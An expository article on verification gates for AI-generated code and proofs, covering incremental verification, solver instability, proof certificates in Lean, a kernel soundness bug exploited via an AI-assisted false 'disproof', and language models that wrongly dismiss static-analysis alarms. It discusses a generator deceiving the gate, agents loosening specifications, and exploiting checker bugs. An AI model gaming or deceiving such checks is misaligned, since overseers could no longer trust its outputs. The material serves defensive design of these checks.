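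Equivalence checking doesn't require contracts, which much existing code lacks. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (Bianculli, Filieri and colleagues, 2026) presents another approach that can work without contracts, for programs in a subset of C. The tool follows the program's syntax tree, which shows how smaller pieces of code fit inside larger ones. After an edit, it re-analyses a fragment around the change and reuses its earlier results for the rest.

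The tool was faster than full re-verification for fully annotated programs, and when annotations were missing, the gains ranged from significant to "striking". This is probably because a verifier without a loop invariant has to work through the loop's repetitions, which makes a full check slow, so avoiding one saves more time. Without annotations, the gain also depended on the program's structure and where the edit occurred.

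### Updating a neural network

Reusing proofs is harder for neural networks, because an update often changes weights throughout the network and may leave no unchanged part to skip. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduces IVAN, a tool that instead reuses the plan of an earlier proof. IVAN can check, for example, whether an image classifier gives the right answer for every slightly altered version of an image.

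The verifier expresses the property as a quantity that must never be negative and calculates a lower bound for it. If the bound is at least zero, the property holds. If the bound is negative and the verifier hasn't found a genuine counterexample, it splits the problem into two cases, based on whether the input to a chosen unit in the network is negative. It then tries to prove each case and splits again if necessary.

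IVAN saves the resulting tree of cases and removes splits that contributed little. When the network changes, it starts from this smaller tree. In a small worked example, this reduced the bound calculations from nine to three.

IVAN calculates the bounds again for the new network, so an outdated tree can waste time but can't cause a false acceptance. Ugare and colleagues proved that the method is sound. They also calculated how much the last layer can change before the old tree might stop working. Let *m* be the absolute value of the old lower bound, ‖*C*‖ the length of the vector that defines the property, and η the largest possible length of the vector entering the last layer. The old tree is guaranteed to work if the size of the weight change is at most

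*m* / (‖*C*‖ · η).

A proof with a wider margin can therefore remain valid after a larger update. If *m* is 2, ‖*C*‖ is 1 and η is 10, the limit is 0.2.

On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions. In one case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. The updates in these tests reduced the numerical precision of the weights, which usually left the old tree useful. When the updates were instead random changes of 10% to every weight, IVAN was slower than starting from scratch on four of five networks. The largest network tested had fewer than 10,000 neurons, so the results don't establish that the method would work for large language models.

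*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* introduced Olive, a later tool that can search first where a counterexample seems most likely. Across 1,445 problems from 15 networks, Olive did much better than IVAN on properties that failed and about as well on properties that held. In a gate, Olive would mainly speed up correct rejections.

### Changes that affect everything

Widely shared contracts limit these savings. Under the assumptions in the table, waiting is better than bypassing the gate for up to 1.8 minutes, long enough to check 54 procedures. Changing a contract with more than 53 callers would exceed that limit. If 95% of edits change one body and 5% change a contract with 300 callers, the average wait is 32 seconds, and the contract changes account for about 30 of those seconds.

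An operator can shorten the wait by running the checks in parallel, since none depends on another's result. Twenty solvers could check the 301 procedures in about 32 seconds, although the total amount of computation would stay the same. Leino and Wüstholz found that caching did more than parallel checking to make Dafny responsive. The finer cache also helps when a developer strengthens a postcondition, because the callers' old results still hold.

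Some properties don't divide neatly into contracts. In an example from *Verse* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), two drones fly on parallel tracks, one above the other. Each drone moves to the track above or below if another comes too close. The verifier examines the possible combinations of moves and finds one that violates the safety condition. Checking either drone's rule alone wouldn't reveal this, so a change to one rule requires a new check of the pair. Verse can reuse some earlier calculations when verifying a similar scenario.

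Software model checkers, which explore the states a program can reach, have a similar problem when a property concerns the whole program. Beyer, Löwe and colleagues (2013) explained in *Precision Reuse for Efficient Regression Verification* that repeating the process for every revision took too much computing power to be practical. They suggested saving the level of detail the checker needed for one version and reusing it for the next. As with IVAN, this gives the checker a better starting point, but it still has to do the new proof.

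### Correct code whose proof stops working

A harmless edit can make the check of a previously accepted program time out, even when the meaning of its proof obligations is unchanged. SMT solvers use heuristics to decide what to try first, and reordering a query's conditions or renaming a variable can lead them to a much slower search.

The Mariposa study (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measured this instability by generating equivalent versions of each query and counting how many the solver could prove. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) built on the method with two widely used solvers, Z3 and cvc5, and 60,000 variants that changed only the order of the conditions. Depending on the solver and type of problem, 0% to 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, compared with 1% to 29% of difficult ones.

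Their queries came from bug-finding tools and a solver competition, so the percentages may not apply to contract-based verifiers such as Dafny. Evans and colleagues do note that Mariposa also found only a small proportion of unstable queries. Even a small proportion can cause a lot of work in a large codebase. Evans and colleagues found that harder queries tended to be less stable, so the proofs that take longest to find are also the most likely to need repair.

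Caching can hide this problem until the operator upgrades the verifier. While the version stays the same, the gate doesn't re-run proofs for unchanged code, so unstable ones can't fail. An upgrade invalidates all the stored results. If 5% of the proofs in the 1,000-procedure codebase are unstable and half of those fail after the upgrade, the operator gets 25 false rejections in unchanged code.

Replacing the solver can cause many more failures. Shah and colleagues tested several solvers on queries from projects that developers had already verified with Z3. Given 60 seconds per query, cvc5 proved 95.3% of a set from the verification language Verus, but only 54.9% of a set from another language, F*. A routine upgrade should be less disruptive than switching solvers, but settings can matter even when the solver stays the same. Z3 normally solves nearly all these queries, but when it also had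 to write out its proofs, it solved only 82.7% of the Verus set within ten seconds.

An operator could postpone upgrades, but the gate would then keep any soundness bugs that the new version fixes. Keeping old results after an upgrade avoids the failures, but the guarantee then depends on both versions being correct. It is safer to store a full proof that a small, separate checker can confirm without repeating the search.

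Researchers have also tried to make the proofs more stable. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) cites Shake, a tool that removes irrelevant information from queries because such information is one cause of instability. Removing assumptions can't make the gate unsound, since a proof that works with fewer assumptions also works with more. However, the tool could remove something the proof needs and cause a false rejection. Dafny's "free facts" instead supply useful consequences of general rules in advance, so the solver has less to search for.

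Even so, some proofs will need repair. Why3, another verification platform, tracks how proof goals change and tries to match old proofs to new goals. According to Leino and Wüstholz, it had automatically maintained more than 100 program proofs for over two years.

AI agents may reduce the remaining work. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes returning to code he had proved seven years earlier in SPARK, a language for high-integrity software. The code was still correct, but the latest prover could no longer verify it. He expected the repair to take several days. With a few high-level hints, an AI agent did it in about an hour, and running the prover took most of the session. The agent then reduced the time limit the proof needed from 600 seconds to 120.

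This is a single case from an executive at AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, and his estimate of several days is not a measured comparison. The agent's task was also easier because the code already contained much of the reasoning behind the proof. The prover checked the agent's work, so a bad suggestion would normally cause another failure instead of a false acceptance. That protection is lost if the agent can loosen a specification or add unproved assumptions, so an operator who automates repairs should have a person review any change to either.

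## Having the generator supply the proof

The generator can find a proof and submit it with the output as a certificate. The gate then only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one.

Many verifiers need a loop invariant to prove that the earlier loop, which adds up the eight temperature readings, is safe. If the generator supplies the invariant 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 8, where *i* is the position and the loop stops at 8, the gate can confirm it in two steps. First, the invariant holds at the start because *i* is 0. Second, if it holds at the beginning of a pass and the loop hasn't stopped, *i* is between 0 and 7, so the read is safe and adding one leaves *i* at 8 or less. A wrong guess, such as 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 7, fails at the second step because a pass that starts at 7 ends at 8.

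A checker can work through every step of a fully written-out proof because the number of steps is finite, but the search for a proof may never end.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) builds a protocol on this difference. The protocol is for a computer (the consumer) that has to run a program from an untrusted source (the producer), as when an operating-system kernel loads a user's network filter.

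The consumer publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may read only positions 0 to 7. The producer writes the program, adds hints such as loop invariants, and works out the proof obligations that the policy creates. It proves them by any method and sends the program and proof together. The consumer derives the obligations again from the program, and a small checker tests whether the proof establishes them. If it does, the program can run at full speed without further safety checks.

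The consumer has to derive the obligations itself, because otherwise the producer could attach a valid proof of something trivial to a dangerous program. This also protects against tampering. If someone alters the program in transit, the obligations may change, and the old proof passes only if it also establishes the new ones, in which case the altered program is safe too.

The consumer still has to trust the policy, the software that derives the obligations, the checker and its logical rules, and whatever runs the accepted program. It doesn't have to trust the producer or its tools. That suits AI systems, because a model that makes mistakes or tries to deceive the gate can't get a false proof past a correct checker. Sun's proposal for eBPF divides the work the same way, with a program outside the kernel as the producer.

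### Proof terms, solver logs and barrier functions

In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a proof is an expression called a proof term, and the statement it proves is the term's type. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof if the term has that type. The AI system or search procedure that built the term can be arbitrarily complicated, since the kernel checks only the result.

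This check is fast enough for most purposes. Lean's Kernel Arena, a public benchmark of proof checkers, includes a 5.9-gigabyte export of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. The official kernel checks it in 33.7 minutes of processor time, estimated from instruction counts. The independent kernel nanoda takes 16.0 minutes, and the fastest listed takes 63 seconds. Mathlib has more than 270,000 theorems, according to Lean, so the official kernel averages roughly seven milliseconds per theorem.

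An SMT solver can produce another kind of certificate, a log of the reasoning that led it to conclude that an obligation can't fail. These logs can be very large. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a related kind of solver to settle a problem about Pythagorean triples, and the proof was about 200 terabytes. Writing the log also slows the solver, as Shah and colleagues found with Z3, so a gate that requires logs will cause some proofs to time out that would otherwise have succeeded. A certificate for a rejection is often much smaller, such as *i* = 8 for the unsafe array function.

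For a control system, the certificate can be a function of the system's state. Suppose a heater warms a radiator, which passes half its stored heat to the room each minute. Let *x* be the room's temperature and *r* the number of degrees by which the stored heat will eventually warm the room. The specification caps *x* at 25 degrees. Watching *x* alone isn't enough, because a room at 25 degrees with a hot radiator will keep getting warmer. The generator can instead supply a controller that adds one degree's worth of heat only when *x* + *r* ≤ 24, together with the barrier function

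*B* = *x* + *r* − 25.

The checker confirms that *B* is at most zero in every permitted starting state and that no step can raise it above zero. The second claim holds because moving heat from the radiator to the room leaves *x* + *r* unchanged, and the controller adds a degree only when there is room for it. Since *r* is never negative, *B* ≤ 0 means that *x* is at most 25. This holds for every future minute, without simulating any of them. A Lyapunov function can similarly be used to prove stability. It is positive everywhere except at a target state and falls at every step, which under standard conditions proves that the system settles at the target.

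A barrier function may be one line long, but the checker has to confirm its properties for infinitely many states. A little algebra is enough here, but if the controller is a neural network, the checker may need an SMT solver, which reintroduces search and timeouts.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The largest certificates so far come from mathematics. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive integers when *n* is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. The run took eleven days and, according to Anthropic, used about six billion output tokens, which is roughly 200,000 per theorem.

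The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that checks each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems its proof relies on are true. This resembles contract-based checking of procedures, and it let dozens of agents work in parallel. But proofs can pass these checks individually and still prove nothing together if, for example, theorem A depends on B and B depends on A. The team therefore recompiled every theorem outside the platform and then built the whole proof as a single project.

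That build fails if the proof contains an unproved placeholder or relies on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 cores, or about 560 core-hours. Much of this work is constructing the proof terms from the source files, so the kernel's check alone takes less compute.

The team also had to check that the agents had proved the right theorem. It used comparator, a tool from the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean. According to comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the operator gives it the submitted solution, a list of permitted axioms and a file containing the intended statement. Comparator confirmed that the statement matched the one in a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel. Nanoda, run with small published patches that made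 it faster, also accepted every declaration in the proof.

These checks greatly reduce what a person has to read. People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. To know what the agents proved, a reader needs to understand that line and the Mathlib definitions behind it. Mistakes in the intermediate statements could waste time but couldn't make the final theorem false. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma and another found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove it. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted effort on a proof that a correct kernel could never accept.

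After an upgrade from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 19% of the proof source files needed individual repair. A gate could avoid much of this work by keeping the finished proof terms.

### Proving which model answered

A certificate can also show how an output was produced. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic and industry collaborators, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. A customer could use the proof to confirm that a provider hadn't substituted a cheaper model, and an outside evaluator could use it to confirm that the public was getting the model the evaluator had tested.

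Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports measurements for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. Proving is about 72 times as demanding per graphics processor as ordinary use of the same model, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

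The prover handles about 110 tokens a second on one graphics processor with 24 processor cores, so proving 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds, and checking the proof may take longer. The client still gains a lot because it can check the proof with only an ordinary processor and a 6.5-megabyte file that commits the provider to the model's weights. A check of about 20 seconds is also well within the 1.8 minutes that the user in the earlier cost model would wait.

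### Who waits for the proof

A quick check doesn't help a user who is waiting for the generator to find the proof. If a coding agent writes a function in one minute, searches for a proof for ten and submits both to a gate that checks them in a second, the user waits about eleven minutes. In the cost model, *w* has to include that search unless the user can do something else in the meantime.

It is also hard to predict how long a search will take. On the morning of the fifth day, the Fermat agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, a major ingredient of the proof. The agents finished it that evening. An estimate could just as easily be too short, which would be a problem for an operator with a deadline.

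Supplying proofs saves the most work when many consumers check the same output. If ten thousand devices install one program, the producer searches for a proof once and each device runs only the quick check. FlashProve spreads part of its computation in a similar way, with a 39-minute preparation for each model covering about 16 million requests. For a script that one person runs once, supplying a proof may take more total work than having the gate search for it, because someone still has to do the search and the gate also has to check the result.

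False rejections also remain, because the gate has to reject a safe function if the generator can't prove it safe. The effect on the user is the same as when a coarse analysis raises a false alarm. But a better generator can reduce *q* without any change to the gate. An operator can replace the model every month without re-examining the checker, whereas every improvement to the gate's own analysis adds code that someone has to trust.

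Organising the search better can have the same effect. Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The effort succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, which kept a shared map of the theorems and their dependencies. The kernel's standard of proof did not change.

### When the checker has a bug

All of this depends on a correct checker, and in July 2026 researchers found a bug in Lean's kernel. When the kernel processed certain nested data types, it dropped an unused parameter without checking it. An attacker could put an invalid expression there and make the kernel accept a proof of "False", a statement that can never be true. Since any statement follows from False, the attacker could then have proved anything.

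According to the Lean developers' postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in number theory, on 25 July. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug, and the developers pushed a fix within about an hour. Only a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel could trigger the bug, because an earlier stage of Lean checks the missing parameter in ordinary code. That is some comfort to honest users, but a gate for AI outputs has to assume that the generator might write such a program.

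Lean (2026) acknowledges in its release notes that Comparator didn't protect against the bug. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but a week-old version of it also accepted Kumar's proof because that version had an unrelated fault, and the proof exploited both at once. An up-to-date version of either kernel would have rejected the proof.

Lean version 4.33.1, released on 21 August, fixed several more bugs (Lean, 2026). One arose because the kernel cached which expressions it had found equal and combined those results, so the result of one check could depend on which checks it had already run. OpenAI's internal models found this bug. Nanoda rejected the false proofs that exploited it but accepted a false proof based on another of the bugs.

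The Fermat run ended four days before that release. Nothing suggests that its proof relied on any of these bugs, and anyone can run the published files through a corrected kernel. Such bugs matter more when there is no human proof to compare with. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. The next day, after running Lean's checker, the Lean FRO declared "full confidence" in the proof.

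The same article argues that cross-checking works because a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another. This argument is reasonable for accidental errors but weaker against a generator that looks for faults, since it can combine two different bugs in one proof, as Kumar's did. Kernels can also share a bug when one copies another's code. The developers found that lean4lean, another checker, had the July bug because its handling of data types was ported from the official code.

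Running several up-to-date kernels is still worthwhile because it makes a successful attack harder, and the Arena's timings suggest that it adds little delay. In its roadmap to February 2027, the Lean FRO plans a single command that rechecks a proof with every kernel shipped with Lean. Requiring every kernel to accept a proof should rarely block a correct one, because a correct proof that one sound kernel accepts will normally pass the others. An operator should treat any disagreement between kernels as a refusal until someone has explained it.

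Other parts of Lean can mislead users too. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, showed a short, nonsensical proof with Lean's marks of approval beside it. The fault was in a function that cuts up strings of text, and the kernel was sound in this case.

### What the certificate covers

Even a flawless checker establishes only the statement attached to the certificate. FlashProve can prove that a certain model wrote a reply, but the reply may still be false or dangerous. The Fermat proof contains theorems named after Ribet and Mazur, but these cover only what the argument needs, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general results.

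The statement may also be about an idealised version of the software actually running. FlashProve's developers proved their protocol sound in Lean, but they don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all agree. A post discussed on Hacker News described two bugs in a program verified in Lean. One was a denial-of-service weakness that the specification didn't cover, and the other was a memory error in Lean's C++ runtime, which the proofs assumed to be correct.

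## Removing false alarms from sound analysers

If the generator doesn't supply a proof, the gate has to analyse the output itself, and it refuses the output whenever it can't rule out an alarm. Some methods of reducing false alarms keep the gate sound, but others, including many that use language models, also let real errors through.

### Why a sound analyser raises false alarms

Many sound analysers use abstract interpretation, a theory that Cousot and Cousot (1977) presented in *Abstract interpretation* to unify analysis techniques that had seemed unrelated. Instead of running the program on every input, the analyser calculates a set of states that includes every state the program can reach, and usually some that it can't. If the set contains no error states, the program can't reach one, and the gate can accept it. If the set contains an error state that the program can't reach, the analyser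 raises a false alarm.

Suppose *x* can be anything from 0 to 10, and a program runs three steps:

*y* := *x*

*z* := *x* − *y*

*result* := 1 / (*z* + 1)

Here *z* is always 0, so the program divides by 1. An interval analysis, which tracks only each variable's range, puts both *x* and *y* between 0 and 10. It then calculates that *z* is between 0 − 10 = −10 and 10 − 0 = 10. That range includes −1, which would make the program divide by zero, so the analyser raises an alarm.

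An analyser's abstract domain is the kind of fact it stores. A domain that stores differences between variables would record *x* − *y* = 0 after the first step, which fixes *z* at 0 and removes the alarm. The analyser stays sound when it combines the two domains, because each describes a set that contains every reachable state, and so the intersection of those sets does too.

Loops cause false alarms in another way. The earlier loop over the eight temperature readings stops when the position equals 8. An interval analysis finds that the position is 0, then 0 to 1, then 0 to 2, and so on. Some loops would take too long to follow like this, so the analyser jumps to a larger range (called widening), here "0 or more", and confirms that another pass stays inside it. The loop's test for 8 doesn't narrow this range, because removing 8 from the middle would leave a gap that an interval can't represent.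 The analyser therefore reports that the loop might read position 9, and the gate rejects correct code.

### How Astrée reached zero false alarms

Researchers at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris built Astrée, a sound analyser for C programs that control machines such as aircraft. It looks for runtime errors such as division by zero and arithmetic overflow. According to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée first reached zero false alarms on the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340. *AstréeA*, a paper on a later version of the tool, says the Airbus results disprove the belief that sound analysers raise too many false alarms to be useful for verification.

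Souyris and Delmas report in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that Astrée first raised a small number of false alarms, which Airbus then had to eliminate by tuning the analysis. Even a few false alarms matter for a gate, because one is enough to make it refuse a program.

Astrée's octagon domain stores limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables, so it can record *x* − *y* = 0. For 1,000 variables, an interval analysis stores 2,000 numbers, whereas octagons can need about two million. Doubling the number of variables multiplies the memory octagons need by four and the time by about eight. Astrée limits both by relating variables only within small groups.

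Astrée can widen a loop variable's range in stages, stopping at chosen thresholds. If 8 is a threshold, the analyser tries the range 0 to 8 before "0 or more". The loop's test excludes 8, which leaves 0 to 7 for the read. Adding one gives 1 to 8, which fits inside the range already tried, so the analysis finishes without an alarm. Each extra threshold can add another round of analysis.

Trace partitioning preserves facts that the analyser would otherwise lose when two paths meet. Suppose a program sets *d* to 1 in one branch and −1 in the other, then divides by *d*. An interval analysis that merges the branches gets a range from −1 to 1, which includes 0, so it raises a false alarm. Trace partitioning analyses the division separately for each branch and finds it safe in both. But each split can double the number of cases, so the analyser has to partition selectively and merge the cases again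 soon afterwards.

AbsInt, which sells Astrée, reports that the 2003 analysis of a 132,000-line Airbus flight-control program took 80 minutes and 300 megabytes of memory on a 32-bit PC. A 64-bit machine took 50 minutes and 580 megabytes. Either wait is short in aircraft development, but far longer than the 1.8 minutes after which the user in the earlier cost model prefers to bypass the gate. Computers are much faster now, but programs have grown too. Cousot (2007) put the A380's primary flight-control software at a million lines.

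A sound analyser can raise no false alarms on one program, even though no sound automatic checker can reach the right verdict on every program. Delmas and Souyris attribute this precision to two kinds of specialisation: the tool's designers first adapt it to one class of properties and one family of programs, and users then tune it for each program. *INS*, a project page from France's national research agency (ANR), describes software whose tasks run asynchronously as a much harder problem, for which the researchers had to build another specialised analyser.

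This is a serious limitation for a gate that has to accept whatever an AI system writes. An operator could instead require the generator to write only the kinds of programs the analyser handles well. Such unusual coding rules may be easier to impose on a language model than on a team of programmers, who can get bored following them. Programs outside the chosen family would still fail, and someone would have to decide whether the model could do its job without them.

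Users can also remove alarms by telling the analyser about the program's surroundings, for instance that a sensor never reports more than 60 degrees. If that is wrong, the analyser may accept a program that overflows when the sensor reports a higher temperature. As with the earlier world models, someone has to establish the limit by measuring the device.

### Adding detail only where it is needed

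Astrée's designers chose most of its domains in advance. In 2000 Clarke and colleagues introduced counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which starts with a very coarse model of the program and uses false alarms to find and add missing detail.

In the division example, the checker might begin without recording any relation between *x* and *y*. It finds a possible route to an error in which *z* is −1. Before reporting the error, it uses a solver to test whether a real run could follow that route. Such a run would require *y* = *x*, *z* = *x* − *y* and *z* = −1 to be true together, which is impossible. The checker uses this contradiction to identify the missing fact, *x* = *y*, adds it to the model and tries again. This time it finds no route to an error, which completes the proof. If the solver had found a real run, the checker would have reported a genuine counterexample.

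The method is sound because the coarse model includes every real run, and each refinement removes only impossible runs. It can avoid tracking relations that the proof never uses. But if the checker tracks *k* true-or-false facts, the model can have up to 2ᵏ combinations of their values.

Refinement may also never finish. If a loop raises *x* and *y* by one on each pass, the checker might derive that *y* is 1 when *x* is 1, then that *y* is 2 when *x* is 2, without ever deriving *x* = *y*. The gate then rejects the program because the result is inconclusive. Beyer and colleagues propose saving the checker's level of detail between versions, which avoids repeating the same refinement after every edit.

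### Grouping alarms with one cause

A single fact that the analyser can't prove can cause dozens of alarms. Suppose a function reads the temperature array at position *i* in twelve places, and the analyser can't prove that *i* is between 0 and 7. It could raise twelve alarms, but if the first read is safe and *i* doesn't change, the other eleven are safe too. The analyser can therefore report only the first read and assume afterwards that *i* is in range, because any run where *i* is out of range has already hit the reported error.

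This takes almost no extra time or memory, since the analyser only narrows a range it already stores. In the cost model, grouping reduces the rework *r*, because the author has one problem to investigate, but not the false rejection rate *q*, because the gate still refuses the function.

Grouping alarms only by resemblance is unsafe. Two alarms may have similar wording and involve similar code, but one may be false and the other real. If a reviewer checks the false one and dismisses both, the gate could let a real error through.

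### Ranking alarms and reporting only provable bugs

Statistical ranking puts the alarms most likely to be real at the top of the list. No real alarms are lost if someone reads the whole list. But an automatic gate can use the ranking to reduce refusals only by ignoring alarms below some score, and some of those may be real.

The accuracy of such a filter can also be misleading. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that some learned alarm classifiers had benefited from data leakage, where information from the test cases gets into the training data. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), Du, Feng and colleagues tested an older classifier, LineVul, on 433 alarms from the technology company Tencent. LineVul labelled every alarm false and still scored 76%, because 328 of the alarms were false.

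Other tools report an error only if they can prove that it happens. O'Hearn, one of the developers of Infer, gave this approach a logical foundation in 2020 with incorrectness logic. A traditional program logic proves that every final state lies within a described set. Incorrectness logic instead proves that the program can reach every state in the described set. If *U* is that set and *R* is the set of reachable states, then *U* ⊆ *R*, so any error in *U* is real.

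Such a tool can skip difficult paths without raising a false alarm, which makes it fast and pleasant to use. But it may skip the path that contains the error, so finding nothing doesn't show that a program is safe. A gate that accepted every program with no proven bug would have no false rejections but an unknown number of false acceptances.

An operator can still use both kinds of tool together. The gate accepts or refuses each program based on the sound analyser's result, and the bug-proving tool then examines the refused programs. If it proves a bug, the refusal was correct and the program's author can start on a fix. The other refusals remain uncertain, and engineers who want to make the analyser more precise can search them for false alarms.

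### Google's rule for false positives

*Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes Google's platform for running analysis tools on proposed code changes. It defines an "effective false positive" as any report that a developer chooses not to act on. Tools that run during code review must keep these below 10% of their reports, and checks that stop a program from building must keep them essentially at zero.

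A correct report can count as an effective false positive. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes a check for calls that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. The function accepted only one kind of placeholder, and about once a week a developer who had used another kind complained that the check was wrong. The check was right every time, and the complaints stopped once the team changed its message to explain the placeholder restriction.

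Google may count an incorrect report as useful if it leads the developer to make the code clearer. Its example is a warning about the `contains` method of a hash table. The method looks for a value, but programmers often mean to look for a key. A developer who did mean to look for a value may still switch to the more clearly named `containsValue`.

Google chose this measure because developers decide whether to keep using a tool. Its earlier attempts with an analyser called FindBugs showed that correctness alone was a poor guide to a warning's value. During a company-wide event in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 FindBugs warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings correctly identified bugs that weren't worth fixing. Recording a developer's reaction is also much easier than establishing whether a warning is correct, which could take an expert half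 an hour.

In practice, Google compares clicks on "Not useful" with clicks on "Please fix". If "Not useful" clicks exceed 10% of "Please fix" clicks, the team disables the tool until its author improves it. By January 2018, reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times a day. These counts omit everyone who ignored a report without clicking, so the share of effective false positives under the original definition was probably higher.

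The rule is a good guide to whether people will tolerate a gate, since they react to the burden they perceive, but it doesn't measure false acceptances. A tool can score perfectly by reporting only obvious errors, and Google's criteria for build-stopping checks exclude some serious problems because the tools can't always detect them correctly. If the operator of a sound gate disabled every check that annoyed people, the gate would stop enforcing its specification. The operator could instead use the same clicks to find and fix confusing messages and imprecise analyses.

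### Language models that dismiss alarms

At Tencent, an analyser called BkCheck scans every code change before it enters the codebase. Developers there told Du and colleagues that reviewing each alarm by hand takes 10 to 20 minutes. More than 90% of the alarms were false, counting those the researchers excluded because the records were incomplete. Many teams would like a language model to review alarms instead.

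The most effective method in the Tencent study was LLM4PFA, which combines a language model with program analysis to decide whether a run of the program could reach the reported error. *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025) introduced the method and tested it on 364 warnings from Linux and two other open-source projects, where it removed 72% to 96% of the false ones. At Tencent it removed 94% to 98% of false alarms, depending on the model, but it also dismissed 12% to 25% of the 105 real bugs.

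Each alarm took the models about 2 to 110 seconds and cost at most 12 cents. Du and colleagues suggest that LLM4PFA could replace at least one round of human review without compromising reliability. That is hard to accept, because the version they recommend for this purpose dismissed 14% of the real bugs.

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested AI agents that could search the code before judging an alarm. The tests used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of which contain a deliberate vulnerability. At least one of four ordinary security scanners raised an alarm on 98.3% of the safe programs. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, cut this to 6.3%, but it dismissed 22% of the real vulnerabilities (314 of 1,411).

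The agent's error rate varied widely by type of vulnerability. It missed 1.1% of SQL injections, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, but 84.5% of weak hashing cases. The agent could usually trace an attacker's data through the code, but whether an algorithm is too weak is partly a question of policy, and the agent often treated such alarms as advice on good practice.

On 50 alarms from real Java projects, the agent that removed the most false alarms (93.3%) also dismissed two thirds of the real vulnerabilities. A more cautious combination of agent and model dismissed no real vulnerabilities but removed only 38.7% of the false alarms. On 50 alarms from recent C and C++ code, however, an agent identified 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed one of 28 real problems. These samples are too small to show how often agents err in practice. Xiong and Zhang advise against letting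 agents suppress alarms automatically.

These studies used older models, and newer ones will probably make fewer mistakes. The gate would still be unsound, because nothing checks the model's reasons for dismissing an alarm. For a company whose staff already review alarms by hand, a model might still be an improvement, because tired reviewers miss bugs too.

### Leaving the decision to the analyser

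A language model can also help without making the final decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes EVIDENT, a system that removes an alarm only if a sound analyser, Frama-C/Eva, rules out the reported error. Analysing the whole Linux kernel this precisely would be impractical, so the model writes a harness, a small program that sets up just enough of the kernel for Eva to examine the suspicious code.

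One of their examples shows why they didn't want the model to decide. A driver for Android phones rejects any count above 16, then uses the count to fill an array of 16 items. The check looks sufficient, and both an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers dismissed the alarm. But the driver checks the count as a 64-bit number, then stores it in 32 bits. The value −(2³² − 17) passes the check because it is negative, but it becomes 17 when stored, so the driver writes past the end of the array.

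A model could repeat this mistake in the harness by limiting the count to the range 0 to 16. Eva would correctly find no error in the harness, although the real driver has one. EVIDENT therefore requires every relevant number to cover the full range of its type. It also checks that the harness reaches the suspicious operation and doesn't skip part of the reported route to it. If a check fails, the model can revise the harness. The alarm stays if the model can't produce a valid one.

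Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings from Android drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. The table compares it with BugLens and Codex, which let the model decide, and with altered versions of EVIDENT. All used GPT-5.5.

| Method | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 | 11 |
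| EVIDENT, if the model chooses input ranges and nothing checks the harness | 116 | 9 |
| EVIDENT, if the model makes the final decision | 98 | 4 |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |

Only the full version of EVIDENT kept all 40 real bugs, though BugLens and Codex removed more false alarms and BugLens had the highest overall accuracy. With three other models, EVIDENT still kept all 40 but removed fewer false alarms, as few as 78. When GPT-5.5 was allowed to overrule Eva, EVIDENT dismissed four real bugs and removed fewer false alarms. Three of those dismissals came from errors about how C handles integers.

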